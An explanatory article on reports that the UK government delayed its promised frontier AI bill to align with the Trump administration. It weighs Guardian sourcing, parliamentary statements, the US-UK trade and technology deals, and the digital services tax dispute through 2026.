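# Reports that the UK delayed its AI bill to align with the Trump administration

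## The promised bill and the change of government in Washington, July 2024 to February 2025

Before it won the general election of July 2024, the British Labour Party promised a law on the most capable artificial intelligence models. The AI bill would have applied to a handful of companies, nearly all of them American. In February 2025 the Guardian, citing unnamed Labour sources, reported that ministers were delaying the bill to align with Donald Trump's new administration. The government had still not introduced it by December 2026, and how far the wish to align with Trump explains the delay remains in dispute.

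These models, known as frontier AI, are the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. From July 2024, Peter Kyle was responsible for British policy on them as head of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A team inside DSIT, the AI Safety Institute, tested frontier models by agreement with their makers. Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and both names are abbreviated AISI.

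### A pledge, then one sentence in the King's Speech

Labour's plan dates from its time in opposition, when Kyle was its science spokesman and the Conservative Rishi Sunak was prime minister. Kyle wanted companies that planned to train a model beyond a certain level of capability to report the plan, test the model under independent oversight and protect it against theft, according to the Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology*. The article quotes his complaint that Sunak was being "left behind by the US and EU". Joe Biden was then president, and his executive order of October 2023 required the makers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the American government, so keeping up with Washington was at that point an argument for a British law.

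The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto gave less detail. Its chapter on growth, *Kickstart economic growth*, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and a ban on sexually explicit deepfakes.

The King's Speech, written by ministers and read out by the monarch, opens a new session of Parliament and lists the bills the government plans to introduce. On 17 July 2024 Charles III announced that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation to place requirements on" the developers of the most powerful AI models. The published text, the UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), gives the names of planned bills in square brackets after the relevant passages, but no name follows the sentence on AI. The government planned 40 bills in total, according to the Institute for Government's *What was in the 2024 King's Speech?*.

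The omission of an AI bill from the King's Speech surprised people who followed the subject, because newspapers had predicted one. In *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, published the same day, Deniston, Edwards and Bond of the law firm Bird & Bird guessed that ministers, two weeks into office, had not yet worked out the detail. The omission shows that the bill was already running behind nearly four months before the American election, so the Trump administration did not cause this early delay. The government could still introduce the bill, since, as the Institute for Government pointed out, governments may introduce bills that they left out of the speech.

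### What the bill was to do

Ministers described a short law that would make existing voluntary agreements between the companies and the government legally binding. It would also move AISI out of DSIT and make it an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not direct from day to day. Computing reported before the American election that Kyle had told technology firms he would not let the law grow into a "Christmas tree bill", to which everyone adds a favourite measure.

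The agreements dated from the AI Safety Summit that Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The chair's statement from its session on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. All of these except Mistral, which is French, are American or American-owned, so a British law built on the agreements would apply almost entirely to American business.

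In the statement, governments and companies "recognised the importance" of working together on tests before and after a model's release, and expressed a "shared ambition" to put that into practice. The statement contains no deadline or penalty and does not define the models it covers. British ministers later used firmer language in a statement to the UK Parliament, welcoming "commitments" from the companies to allow AISI to test frontier models before deployment.

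The arrangement worked for some companies. Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the House of Lords on 21 November 2024 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those giving AISI access to models before and after release. He added that AISI had that week published a detailed report on its tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024).

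The case for legislating is that a voluntary agreement leaves most of the important decisions to the company, including whether a model counts as new, which version the testers see, how many days they get before launch, and whether to take part next time. A company that holds back a release for testing also loses ground to any rival that does not. A law would have to settle these decisions in advance by setting a threshold for the models it covers and specifying when developers must come forward, what they must hand over, and what happens if they refuse. Every developer above the threshold would then face the same delay. For companies based in California, the penalty would presumably involve fines or restricted access to the British market, which could turn a modest safety law into a trade dispute.

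On 3 December 2024 Kyle told a committee of MPs that nobody could go on television and justify leaving such a powerful technology to "a voluntary code among the companies themselves". He also sought to reassure the companies, saying that he was "merely" putting the voluntary code on a statutory footing and would not change the existing level of regulation. According to a correction printed with the transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), "the voluntary code" meant the commitments agreed at the AI safety summits. Hersey (2024) covered his remarks for the trade press under the headline *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*. Much of what Kyle had proposed in opposition, such as a duty to report planned training runs, was missing from his account of the bill to the committee.

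The bill might not have compelled companies to submit to tests, although most press coverage implied that it would. Asked about mandatory safety testing at the speech where he promised "binding requirements", Vallance said that the voluntary model, which made big companies want to come to AISI, "is the correct one". SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* says that the government, in its reply to the Commons committee, described a statutory footing for AISI as a way to strengthen AISI's "voluntary collaboration role". Ministers may have meant that the law would fix the general commitments and leave testing to cooperation, or they may not have agreed among themselves. The same reply promised to consult "shortly" on detailed proposals, which would have settled the matter, but by February 2025 ministers had published neither a consultation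 nor a draft bill.

### A promise made the day after Trump's election

At a Financial Times conference in London on 6 November 2024, Kyle said that the voluntary agreement was "working" but that Britain would legislate on the risks of AI in the next year. Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle* reproduces the opening of the newspaper's report, which also gives a looser timetable, saying MPs would see the bill in the current parliament, which can last five years. *UK's new government makes moves on AI safety*, from the City law firm Linklaters, follows the tighter timetable and puts the legislation in 2025.

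Americans had voted the day before, and Kyle may well have decided what to say before he knew the result. But Vallance repeated the commitment two weeks later, and Kyle did so again in December, so Trump's victory alone did not make ministers drop the bill in public.

When peers asked whether the British plan was closer to the American or the European approach, Vallance said it was closer to the American, because it dealt with new technologies and left individual sectors to their existing regulators. The European Union's AI Act is much broader and covers many everyday uses of AI. Vallance also said that AISI had worked closely with the United States to launch an international network of safety institutes, which was meeting in California that week. He was describing US policy under Joe Biden, who had two months left in office.

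### Washington changes course

Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day, ending the federal requirement that developers report their safety tests. Three days later he signed an order that called for a plan to secure American dominance in AI and told officials to look for Biden-era measures that stood in the way. The British plan to put safety testing into law had not changed since November, when it looked similar to American policy, but by the end of January it had no counterpart in Washington.

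Vice-President JD Vance explained the new line to foreign governments on 11 February at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley meeting. He began by saying he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He said excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and that he was glad to find a "deregulatory flavor" in the conference. He also said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", a line The Spectator put at the top of its transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

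Vance said the administration was troubled by reports that foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws on US tech companies", and that America "cannot and will not accept that". His examples, according to Roll Call's transcript *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), were European Union laws on online content and data protection. The British bill was not among them, but his description would still have covered it, because its purpose was to put legal obligations on a group of companies that were nearly all American. He attached no specific threat to the warning, and he invited other countries to follow the American model only "if it makes sense for your nations".

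### Britain's two moves in February 2025

The summit ended with a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Sixty governments and international bodies signed it, including France, Germany, Japan, India, China and the European Union, but the United States and Britain did not. Kyle attended in place of Keir Starmer, the prime minister. Asked about the declaration, Starmer's spokesman said Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interests", according to The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit*.

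The fullest official explanation came five months later from Baroness Twycross, the minister for gambling and heritage, who had no responsibility for AI. After being asked about the subject in the House of Lords, she followed up with a letter on 24 July. Britain agreed with much of the declaration, she wrote, but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not address the harder questions about national security (Twycross, 2025). She added that Britain had signed other agreements at the same summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

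The government had already given the same two grounds on the day, months before the summer, as the fact-checking charity Full Fact noted in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). The text, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, is consistent with both. It does not mention national security, and on governance it mostly supports discussions already under way elsewhere.

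These are reasons for finding the declaration weak, but a weak declaration that imposed no obligations was easy to sign. Ukraine, Finland and South Korea, which have pressing security worries of their own, signed it. So critics looked for another motive and pointed to America, which had also refused. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* took Britain's refusal as a hint that it would now rely, like America, on "unfettered innovation" for growth. That reading rests on the coincidence of the two refusals and on timing. It doesn't easily explain why Britain signed the agreement on sustainability, which a government set on copying Washington's objections had good reason to avoid. It seems most likely that ministers had real complaints about the text and that the American refusal made it easier to act on them.

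Kyle announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February, three days after Vance's speech. The institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would also run a new team on criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also said that the government had formed a partnership with Anthropic, one of the companies the AI bill would bind, and hoped to make more such deals.

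Kyle insisted that AISI's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus had been on security from the start. The record only partly supports them. After Bletchley, Sunak's ministers told the UK Parliament that AISI would cover risks ranging from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to the loss of human control over AI. Kyle's announcement dropped the social harms. Vance had just attacked European governments over bias and free speech, promising that American AI would stay free of "ideological bias" and would not become a tool of censorship. The change could therefore be read as a gesture towards Washington.

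AISI kept its remit over dangers from AI models themselves. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) warned that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain could not ignore this. He had told AISI to test models wherever they came from. Work on bias would continue elsewhere in DSIT. Kyle's concerns are close to those that had justified the bill, and they are hard to reconcile with Computing's claim that AISI would drop the risks of AI in favour of cybersecurity and crime.

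The renaming also illustrated the ministerial control that the promised law was meant to limit. In December Kyle had told MPs that giving AISI its own statute would keep it out of the "rough and tumble of politics" and stop any minister, including him, from playing games with it. Ten weeks later AISI was still part of his department, and he could rename it and narrow its focus with a speech. His letter to Onwurah is dated 24 February 2025, the day the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill.

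## The reports of 2025 and the government's answers

On 24 February 2025, Eleni Courea reported in the Guardian article *UK delays plans to regulate AI* that ministers had delayed the bill "as the UK government seeks to align itself with Donald Trump's administration". Much of the later commentary on the delay draws on this one article, which had more evidence for some of its claims than for others.

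Of the reported claims, the new timetable has the best support. Three Labour sources "briefed on the plans" told Courea that ministers had meant to publish the bill before Christmas 2024, and that Parliament would now not see it before the summer. The sources agreed on the dates, and no bill appeared before the summer, though a "Labour source" can be an adviser, an MP or a party official, and may have heard about the decision without taking part in it. The missed Christmas target was private. In public, Kyle had promised only to legislate within the next year, and a bill in the summer of 2025 would have kept that promise.

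The state of the bill is less clear. A senior Labour source said it was "properly in the background", with "no hard proposals in terms of what the legislation looks like". Another source said that a version had existed for months but that its future was now uncertain because of Trump. Both could be right if officials had drafted something that ministers never agreed on. The difference matters because a bill without firm proposals may be late for ordinary reasons, while a draft that ministers set aside after an American election suggests that the election contributed to the delay.

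Courea had only one source for the motive, the second person, whose words she paraphrased as "because of Trump". She quoted only the senior source directly, and those quotations do not mention Trump or the United States. She gave no source for saying that Trump's election had "led to a rethink". The rest of her case was circumstantial: Trump had revoked Biden's order, Vance had attacked European regulation, Britain had refused to sign the Paris declaration, and Peter Mandelson, the ambassador in Washington, had reportedly drafted proposals to make Britain the main hub for American AI investment.

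That single account also gives two motives for the delay. Ministers did not want to offend Trump's government by regulating American companies, and they did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The Guardian put the second, commercial motive directly under its headline and attributed it to a "Labour source".

Ministers who feared offending Washington could have gone ahead with the bill if Trump's officials had told them they did not mind. That assurance would not have been enough for ministers who feared losing investment, because they would have worried about how company boards would react under any president. Trump's victory would still have made that worry worse, since a company choosing between California and London could now expect lighter federal rules in the US.

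Some evidence suggests that the commercial worry came first. When the King's Speech of July 2024 left the bill out, well before Trump's victory, a technology executive outside government told the Financial Times they suspected that ministers "didn't want to upset their growth narrative", according to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*.

### How the claim hardened as others repeated it

The Guardian's print edition of 25 February ran Courea's story under the headline *'No hard proposals' UK bill was delayed by Trump re-election* (2025). The headline presented as fact what one source had told her.

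Other publications followed the Guardian. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* gave the same three Labour sources, dates and government response, and added comments from two lawyers. Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025), a law firm's note of 6 March, credited the Guardian but more carefully described a "possible shift in policy" and a bill that might not come at all. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* went further than the Guardian, claiming that "fears of a backlash by the new American administration" had delayed the bill repeatedly. Courea had reported one delay and hadn't mentioned a backlash. None of these pieces offered a new source for the motive, so they do not corroborate her report.

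In March Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science and technology committee, told the Guardian that she had understood the bill to be "coming soon" but now doubted it. She said her committee had asked Vallance whether the bill's absence was a response to the "significant criticism of Europe's approach to AI" from Vance and Elon Musk. Onwurah was well placed to press ministers and voiced the suspicion on the record, but she did not claim to know the answer.

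TechRepublic's write-up of the interview, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025), also restated the February story. It said Labour sources had told the Guardian that ministers were holding the bill back "in an attempt to please the Trump administration". That phrase does not appear in the February article, whose source had described a broader motive than pleasing Trump.

By 7 June the Guardian no longer attributed the explanation to anyone. *UK ministers delay AI regulation amid plans for more 'comprehensive' bill* (2025) stated as background that ministers had chosen "to wait and align with Donald Trump's administration" because they worried that any regulation might weaken Britain's appeal to AI companies. This presents alignment as a way to attract investment. The article's new sources spoke about copyright and the next timetable, not about why ministers had delayed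 the original bill.

### Kyle's bill and Vallance's "no Bill"

Courea also pointed to an apparent contradiction. Kyle had seemed to tell MPs in December that the bill was well advanced, but Vallance told them in February that it did not exist.

Kyle had been firmest a month earlier, on 5 November 2024, the day of the US election. "I will be introducing legislation that will do two things," he told a House of Lords committee, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). The legislation would make the voluntary code legally binding and make AISI independent. He said the first change would bring "a compulsion" to hand over models for testing before release. This strongly supports the Guardian's description of a bill that would force companies to hand over their models, although Vallance defended voluntary testing later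 that month.

Lord Strasburger had asked Kyle whether the American technology giants might "lump us in" with the European Union. Kyle described the bill but did not answer that part of the question. So before anyone knew who had won the election, at least one peer was worried about how American companies would react.

On 3 December Kyle described the same two measures to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He sounded as if a bill was nearly ready, but according to the transcript he gave no date and did not mention a draft.

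Vallance appeared before the same MPs on 11 February 2025. Jon Pearce, a member of the committee, asked about the bill's progress. Vallance said the government was committed to it and would consult "in due course", but he could not give any further timelines. Pearce then asked whether Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order had affected the drafting. "As I said, there is no Bill at the moment," Vallance replied, adding that there was "a series of discussions around what it might look like" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Science Minister*, 2025).

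The remark that the Guardian contrasted with Kyle's was Vallance's answer to a question about Trump. Vallance avoided the question by saying there was no draft to affect, and did not say whether the repeal had affected the discussions.

The two ministers contradicted each other less than the Guardian's comparison suggests, since Kyle was describing what he wanted the law to do and Vallance was saying that no text existed. A small change in the promised timing may be more revealing. On 17 January, according to SCL, the government was still saying that it would publish its consultation "shortly". By 10 February, three weeks after Trump's inauguration, it was saying "in due course". If events in Washington changed ministers' minds, this suggests that Trump's first weeks in office influenced them more than his election victory did.

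Later in the February hearing, Onwurah mentioned the criticism of the EU's rules at that week's Paris summit, where Vance spoke the same day, and asked whether Britain and the EU would now diverge. Vallance said it was "pretty pointless ending up with completely bespoke regulation in one country", because AI was a global matter. He said Britain was working closely with both the EU and the United States, and that countries that start with different rules usually have to harmonise them quite quickly so that companies can develop international products.

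This differs slightly from the question she described in March, and she may have been thinking of another exchange, or of Pearce's question as well. Vallance's answer suggests a reason for delay other than fear of Trump or competition for investment. A minister who thinks national rules are of little use on their own has a reason to wait when the country where most of the companies are based has just abandoned its rules, even if nobody in Washington has asked him to.

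### What the government said in reply

A government spokesperson responded to the February report with a stock answer that did not address its claim about Trump. The spokesperson said the government "remains committed to bringing forward legislation", was refining its proposals and would hold a public consultation "in due course", so that its approach would be "future-proofed" against a fast-moving technology. Vallance had said almost exactly this in the Lords two weeks earlier, according to Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament. PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* quotes Kyle as saying "We remain committed to bringing forward AI legislation" in July 2024.

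In March a DSIT spokesperson told the Guardian that the government was "clear in its ambition" to legislate, and that its proposals would "incentivise innovation and investment". February's statement had not mentioned investment, though Vallance had already told peers on 10 February that getting regulation right was "good for investment and good for business", as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records. He argued that good rules would attract investment, whereas the Guardian's source had described ministers who feared that rules would drive it away.

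On 29 April Vallance repeated the commitment in the Lords and promised a consultation "later this year", according to Hansard (2025). Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, asked about the scope, timing and purpose of the bill. Vallance answered only on scope, saying the bill would deal with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, and with other new, cutting-edge systems. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones asked whether Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration meant that the government was going backwards. Vallance said it was "most certainly not going backwards" and pointed to AISI's work. Of all the replies, this came closest to rejecting the critics' case, but he defended Britain's record on safety and did not discuss American influence.

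By 21 July 2025 the government was no longer promising a consultation that year. Vallance told peers that it was preparing one and would update Parliament "in due course", according to Hansard for that day. He agreed that the matter was urgent but said it "would be very wrong to try to rush this". Viscount Colville gave Google as an example of the voluntary system failing. He said the company had promised at Bletchley not to release a frontier model without a safety card explaining who had tested it and how, but had released Gemini 2.5 in March without one. He asked whether this strengthened the case for putting testing into law. Vallance described AISI's work in reply but did not say whether testing should become compulsory.

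Camrose then asked whether Labour still wanted to stay close to the EU on AI regulation. Vallance said that Britain was taking a different approach and AI was "not a domestic but a global issue", which Britain had to tackle with the United States and the EU.

In these replies, the government neither confirmed nor denied that the United States was a reason for the delay. Not much follows from that, because governments often decline to discuss anonymous briefings, and this one had good reasons to avoid the subject. A denial might have irritated Washington, and an admission would have angered the government's own MPs. Vallance's July remark is more informative, because he described cooperation with the United States as part of how Britain meant to regulate. He named the EU as well, so he was not describing simple deference to Trump. But the EU already had an AI law and the Trump administration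 opposed having one, so a British government that wanted to move with both would in practice be waiting for Washington.

### The wider bill and the copyright dispute

The June article reported a second, longer delay. Kyle now planned a "comprehensive" bill covering both safety and copyright, which would not be ready before the next King's Speech, expected by several sources in May 2026. Labour had hoped to publish a short bill before Christmas 2024. It was now a large one at least a year away, which Kyle had told technology companies he would not let happen.

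Copyright was part of the debate because companies train AI models on enormous quantities of text, music and images, much of it under copyright. Vallance had told MPs in February that copying a book is plainly illegal, and that the dispute was about web-scraping, in which a machine may go through hundreds of thousands of books to learn how to write one. The government proposed letting companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush backed a campaign against the proposal.

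In the first week of June, the House of Lords voted to amend a separate data bill so that AI companies would have to disclose whether they had used copyrighted material. Ministers rejected the amendment and insisted that the data bill was the wrong place for the issue. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent peer who led much of the opposition, said that ministers had "shafted the creative industries".

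Ministers could offer the peers a promise to deal with copyright in a later AI bill. A government source told the Guardian that ministers thought they could use the AI bill "to find a solution on copyright", and that they would start work on this properly after the data bill had passed. Kyle also offered MPs a cross-party working group on the subject.

The copyright dispute therefore largely explains the second delay, but not the first. In February the Guardian described the AI bill as separate from the copyright proposals, and in late April Vallance was still describing a bill about the most advanced systems, without mentioning copyright. The dispute also did not force ministers to combine the two subjects. A government in a hurry to make safety testing compulsory could have passed a short bill on that and dealt with copyright in another.

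### Explanations closer to home

The bill may have been late because ministers had not worked out what they wanted. The senior Labour source said as much in February, and so did Vallance. On 25 June, when the government had been in office for almost a year, Chris Bryant, the data protection minister, told the Commons, "As soon as we have legislative proposals on AI, we will introduce them", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

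The government had real difficulties to work through. Labour had promised to regulate a "handful of companies", but early in 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek drew worldwide attention, and Vallance told MPs it had shown there would be "more than a handful of companies" making large language models. If so, the government would have to reconsider which companies the law should cover and how it would reach those outside Britain and America. Vallance did not give this as a reason for the delay, however, and Kyle had been able to describe the bill's two main measures without hesitation in November and December. Ministers who badly wanted a law could at least have published a consultation, since consultations are meant to settle open questions. They did not, which suggests the bill had become a lower priority, and the lack of firm proposals does not explain why.

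In *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, Nathan Critch and Darcy Luke, researchers at the University of Manchester, argue that the reason for the delay was economic growth. They call the story of British deference to Trump an "undeniably convenient narrative" and argue that Starmer's government had leaned towards light regulation from the start. Their main evidence is the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for making Britain an AI power by 2030, which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for the government. The plan presents light regulation as a British strength worth preserving. Kyle commissioned it in his first week in office, long before Trump's victory. They also point to the Chancellor's wider campaign against regulation and to the removal of the chair of the competition watchdog, whom ministers saw as an obstacle to growth.

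Critch and Luke's argument is stronger on the Paris declaration, their main subject, than on the bill. They quote Vallance's warning to MPs that over-regulating a fast-moving technology kills it, but in the same answer he added that "if you miss it, you have a problem as well" and confirmed that the government would legislate on frontier models. Throughout the autumn of 2024, Kyle had combined enthusiasm for growth with a firm promise of a law. A belief that ministers held all along cannot by itself explain why their willingness to legislate fell in early 2025. Critch and Luke suggest that poor economic forecasts made growth more urgent. This is plausible, but the forecasts worsened at about the same time as Trump took office, so the timing cannot show which of the two explains the change.

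Public opinion is a less likely cause. In a survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in March 2025, 88% of people in Britain said the government should have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk. Not all businesses opposed rules, either. Steven Farmer, a partner at the law firm Pillsbury, told City AM that companies wanted certainty and that the EU had given it to them, while uncertainty in Britain could hold back investment.

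The growth explanation also overlaps with the Guardian's. According to Critch and Luke, ministers were well aware that the leaders of AI companies would be less likely to invest in Britain if it regulated their models more strictly. Courea's source had said much the same about ministers' reluctance to act. But the source thought Trump's election had put an existing bill in doubt, while Critch and Luke think Labour was already heading towards lighter regulation.

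## The US-UK trade and technology deals, May to December 2025

While the AI bill was on hold, Britain agreed a trade deal with the Trump administration in May 2025 and a technology deal in September. Neither text includes a British promise to give up AI regulation in return for American cooperation. Ministers had already delayed the bill before either deal was agreed. The deals could help explain why it stayed on hold, but they could explain the first delay only if ministers were already trying to protect the negotiations.

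### The trade deal of May 2025

Trump and Starmer announced the general terms of the Economic Prosperity Deal on 8 May 2025. The terms are mostly a plan for further negotiation, and both governments recognised that they were not legally binding. They are most specific about goods. For example, the United States would charge a 10% tariff on the first 100,000 British cars each year, and Britain would let in 13,000 tonnes of American beef duty-free.

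The *General Terms for the United States of America and the United Kingdom* (American Presidency Project, 2025) contains much less on technology. In it, the governments promised to negotiate "an ambitious set of digital trade provisions" and to keep discussing a "transformative technology partnership". They did not mention AI, the digital services tax or any British law on technology companies. The German Marshall Fund's *The US-UK Economic Prosperity Deal* lists digital regulation among the subjects the two sides left for later.

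The promise on digital trade could still affect a future AI law, because trade agreements sometimes restrict what governments can demand from technology companies. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, for example, bars governments from requiring access to source code as a condition of selling software, with an exception for regulators' investigations. A British law that required companies to hand over models before release might have conflicted with a similar clause.

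It is not known whether negotiators discussed one. Ministers told Parliament in October 2025 that the summer's talks had included "digital and technology", according to the UK Parliament's *UK-US Trade* (2025). In February 2026 Lord Stockwood, a minister, said discussions on digital trade were continuing (Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026)). Neither statement gave details.

### AI in the Tech Prosperity Deal

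The two governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, during Trump's state visit. It is a memorandum of understanding on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The AI part mostly concerns joint research, computing infrastructure and exports.

In a line that bears directly on regulation, the governments said in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* that they intended to collaborate on "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". They did not define "pro-innovation", a term Sunak's government had already used in the title of its 2023 white paper on AI regulation. Labour could have used it for the AI bill too, since DSIT had presented its proposals as good for innovation.

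The governments were more specific about regulation elsewhere in the memorandum. They wanted "harmonized, responsible, pro-innovation policy and regulation" for fusion energy, and set targets of two years for nuclear reactor design reviews and one year for site licences. The AI section sets no targets and doesn't mention harmonising rules. The negotiators could have used similar wording for AI if they had meant to bring British AI law into line with American policy.

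The memorandum also covers cooperation between AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The two bodies would exchange staff, work on standards and measurement methods for AI models, and try to better understand what the most advanced models can do. An AISI with statutory powers could also have done all of this. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the two bodies' partnership. "Refocuses" suggests a move away from the safety agenda of the Biden years, but Kyle had already narrowed AISI's work in February.

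Ministers were to set up a working group within six months of the memorandum taking effect. The governments were to hold formal talks within a year, and annually after that, to review progress and choose the next programmes, taking "policy developments" into account. These talks would have given American officials a regular occasion to complain about a British AI law, but no power to stop it.

The memorandum contains no clause limiting British legislation. It creates no legally binding obligations, commits neither side to spend money, and provides for cooperation "within the framework of applicable national legislation". Either government can leave by giving notice.

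The memorandum gave Washington leverage because it "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, so cooperation on AI depended on talks about beef, steel and digital trade. A British AI law would not have broken the memorandum, but if American negotiators had treated the law as a new trade barrier, they could have held up the technology deal.

When Britain changed domestic policy in return for American concessions that year, the two governments put the terms in writing. In a medicines deal agreed in principle in December 2025 and published in April 2026, Britain promised to raise the net price that the National Health Service pays for new medicines by 25%. In return, the United States promised not to put additional tariffs on British pharmaceuticals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-UK Trade Relations* (2026). There is no comparable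 published document on AI. That is some evidence against a formal bargain, but ministers could have agreed not to pursue a bill without putting anything in writing.

### The companies' £31 billion

Two days before the signing, the British government said that American firms including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and CoreWeave had committed a combined £31 billion, mainly to AI infrastructure in Britain, TechInformed reported. Microsoft accounted for £22 billion and Google for £5 billion, according to TechRepublic's *US Puts £31B Tech Deal With UK on Hold*. These corporate investments were separate from the memorandum, although the headline presents them as one deal. Washington could suspend the memorandum without stopping Microsoft from building data centres.

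The pledges support the commercial explanation for the delay. Nearly nine-tenths of the money was to come from Microsoft and Google, both of which the AI bill would probably have covered. Ministers who feared that regulation would drive away investment now had a large sum to lose. But the pledges came seven months after the Guardian's report, and nothing published with them made the money conditional on Britain's AI rules. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) notes that some of the money has since fallen through, citing a Guardian report that OpenAI had pulled out.

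### Washington suspends the deal

The United States suspended the technology deal less than three months after signing it. British officials confirmed the suspension to the Financial Times, which reported it on 15 December 2025. The White House did not immediately respond to questions, according to the Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail (2025).

The next day Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Britain had to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before the deal could resume. The memorandum contains almost the same condition. The British government replied that it looked forward to resuming work "as quickly as possible" (Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025)). Kyle, who had promised the AI bill and was now business and trade secretary, had been in Washington the week before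 for trade talks with the government most likely to object to the bill.

Reports differed on what had annoyed the Americans. The Financial Times emphasised British rules on food and industrial goods. The New York Times also pointed to the digital services tax and online safety rules, which PYMNTS, a payments news site, said remained "a particular source of U.S. frustration". ITPro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* reported that Trump disliked the Online Safety Act. According to a summary of Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain*, British ministers insisted they would not negotiate away digital regulation or tax.

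None of these reports mentions the AI bill. That proves little, because the government had not published a bill or even a consultation, while the tax and the Online Safety Act were already costing American companies money. The bill would be missing from a list of US grievances whether ministers had avoided a quarrel by delaying it or Washington had never cared about it.

Delaying the bill had not secured American cooperation. Washington suspended work on the technology deal in December 2025 even though Britain still had no frontier AI law.

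### The tax and the online safety law

Britain kept the digital services tax and the Online Safety Act despite much more explicit American pressure. The tax takes 2% of the British revenues of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces. Only groups with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide and more than £25 million from British users pay it, and most of them are American.

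In a memorandum of 21 February 2025, three days before the Guardian's report on the AI bill, Trump warned that the United States would investigate taxes and regulations that discriminated against American firms and could respond with tariffs. This threat was more concrete than Vance's warning in Paris, and it too could have covered the AI bill. But it came too late to explain why ministers had become vaguer about the consultation earlier that month.

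Chatham House's *Putting the Digital Services Tax on the table in US negotiations* (2025), published that April, warned that giving up the tax could undermine wider attempts to regulate big technology companies. Starmer's government considered changing the tax, but the May deal left it unchanged, and the US trade representative's office said it was "disappointed". At the end of June, Canada dropped its digital tax to restart trade talks with Trump. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Britain still planned to keep its version (Bloomberg Government's *UK Stands by Digital Tax After Canada Bows to Trump Pressure* (2025)).

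The pressure grew in 2026. In April Trump threatened a "big tariff" on Britain, and the Treasury replied that the digital services tax was "fair" and "proportionate", according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Defends Digital Services Tax as Fair Amid Trump Tariff Threat* (2026). In June he threatened a 100% tariff on any European country that introduced such a tax, without naming Britain. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, applied the threat directly to Britain in August and said it was "not a bluff".

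By then Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister. *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) reported that his government had signalled it was willing to reconsider the tax. Politico described a smaller concession, in which Britain would replace the tax only once an international solution was in place. The Spectator's *Will Britain back down on the digital services tax?* (2026) predicted that Britain would have to give in, comparing the £944 million the tax raised in a year with £200 billion of exports to America. In a letter, Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), campaigners urged Burnham to extend the tax to AI companies instead. The tax was still in place on 4 December 2026, when Sarkar (2026) wrote in *Auntie Beeb’s After Big Tech’s Billions. Uncle Sam’s After Revenge* that Britain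 seemed, "weirdly", to have got away with it.

Kirkwood thinks the Online Safety Act may be even more contentious in Washington. The two governments have not reached an agreement on it either, and the Act remains in force.

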